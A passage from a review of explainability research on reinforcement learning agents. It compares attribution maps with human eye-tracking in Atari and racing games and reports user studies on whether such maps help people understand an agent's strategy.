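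The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. More than half of the final agreement was therefore present before training, probably because both people and untrained networks respond to conspicuous shapes. In later tests, Huber and colleagues found that this kind of map depends little on the output layer, which fits that explanation.

The increase from 0.17 to 0.32 seems to reflect learning. During training, similarity to human gaze had an average correlation of 0.81 with the game score. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, but similarity to a map of on-screen motion had a correlation of only 0.40 with the score. Across agents trained by different algorithms, similarity to gaze also correlated with the score, at an average of 0.63 over five games.

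Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use, because they remember things they aren't looking at. In Breakout, an agent trained to give distant rewards almost full weight was most sensitive to the display of remaining lives, which human players rarely looked at. A player can glance at that display once and remember the number. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues added a second measure, which penalises an agent for missing what a person looks at but not for also using things the person doesn't look at.

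Like a person, an agent with memory could get the number of lives from one frame and use it later. Its map of the current frame might then be dark over the lives display, while its map of the earlier frame is bright there. Comparing human gaze with only the current-frame map would miss the agent's use of the earlier frame.

Guo and colleagues also examined 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that the gaze model did. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted an approaching ghost, much as human gaze would have, but the agent ran into the ghost anyway. In these two games, then, agreement with human gaze was not a reliable sign of competent play.

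### Racing maps and racing drivers

Both Gran Turismo papers compare their maps with human gaze, but neither measured it. Lee and colleagues write that the maps' emphasis on vanishing points, treelines and skylines on straights reflects how professional drivers look at the road. Vasco and colleagues write that their solo agent, like human drivers, uses the horizon on straights and the kerbs in bends.

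For this, both papers cite *Differences between racing and non-racing drivers* (van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues, 2017), which tracked the eyes of seven racing drivers and ten non-racing drivers in a simulator. The main measure of gaze in corners was the horizontal angle between the driver's gaze and the tangent point, where the inside edge of the road appears to reverse direction. The non-racing drivers kept their eyes near that point. The racing drivers looked towards the outside of the first corner as they entered it, then towards and past the tangent point, and outwards again as they left the corner.

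The study didn't measure how often drivers looked at treelines or skylines, so it can't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion about straights. Its findings match the solo agent's maps only partly. The maps' steady emphasis on the inside kerb is more like what the non-racing drivers did, though in one bend the emphasis moved from the inside kerb to the opposite one, which is closer to what the racers did.

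*The racer's gaze* (Lappi, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct check. It recorded a professional driver's gaze over 15 laps of a simulated Barcelona circuit. On the straights, the driver mostly looked at the road far ahead, with occasional glances at brake markers and the steering-wheel display. Only 12 of 840 gaze events (1.4%) were on other trackside scenery. This supports the comparison for the vanishing point but not for the treeline.

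One driver on one circuit can't show what racers do in general, and skilled players don't all look in the same places. *Less Is More* found that higher-skilled racing-simulator players looked less at the track, relative to other features of the display, than lower-skilled players did.

Gaze also differs from attribution because people see sharply only in the centre of their view and have to point their eyes, though they can still notice a treeline from the corner of an eye. The racing agent receives all 4,096 pixels at the same sharpness, so it never has to choose where to look. Its attribution map could match a driver's gaze even if the two used the scene differently, or differ from that gaze even if both used the same landmarks.

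### Can people use the maps?

User studies test whether maps help people judge or predict an agent. Three studies of game-playing agents used maps made by altering parts of the image, and none used Integrated Gradients.

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two of their Breakout agents, first without maps and then with them. One agent had been trained with the planted hint pixels, and the other, a control, with random ones. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

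| Choice of more robust agent | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-pixel agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Without maps, 21 students thought the hint-pixel agent mainly used the ball. With maps, 21 said it used the hint pixels. The maps looked wrong, as faithful maps should when an agent relies on a shortcut, and this helped students identify what the agent was using.

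The effect is encouraging but small, at seven more correct answers. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them a second time without maps or with misleading ones. The shortcut was also easy to spot because it was in a part of the screen where nothing happens in the game, and because the students could compare the two agents. If a driving policy responded to a car's shadow instead of the car, its map would look much less suspicious.

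In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants matched maps of whole objects to clips of a Pac-Man agent, predicted its next move from three previous frames, and explained their predictions. The study concludes that people could link the maps with the right game situations. Success at matching is weak evidence that they understood the agent, because they could also match a plain outline of the ghosts and pellets to a clip. Predicting the next move is the better test. In one clip, 60% of the participants who saw maps expected Pac-Man to keep going down towards the pellets.

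*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared maps with bar charts of the rewards and penalties an agent expected from each action. Its 124 participants watched the agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw maps, one saw bar charts, one saw both, and one saw neither. The maps showed how much the agent's value estimates changed when the researchers altered an object, such as an enemy tank. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four actions the agent would take, then saw the real action and the explanation, according to *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), a reanalysis of the data.

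Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group clearly improved with practice. When participants described how the agent worked, only those who had seen both maps and bars did significantly better than those who had seen neither.

Participants' descriptions also suggest that the two aids helped with different things. Fifteen participants mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it expected to die, and ten of them had seen maps. Since half of all participants saw maps, ten or more of these fifteen would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time. Eight participants noticed that the agent's value estimates were too pessimistic, a flaw caused by its training algorithm. All eight had seen the bars, which would happen by chance about one time in 256. The maps could show that an enemy tank affected the agent's estimate, but only the bars showed how much damage the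 agent expected.
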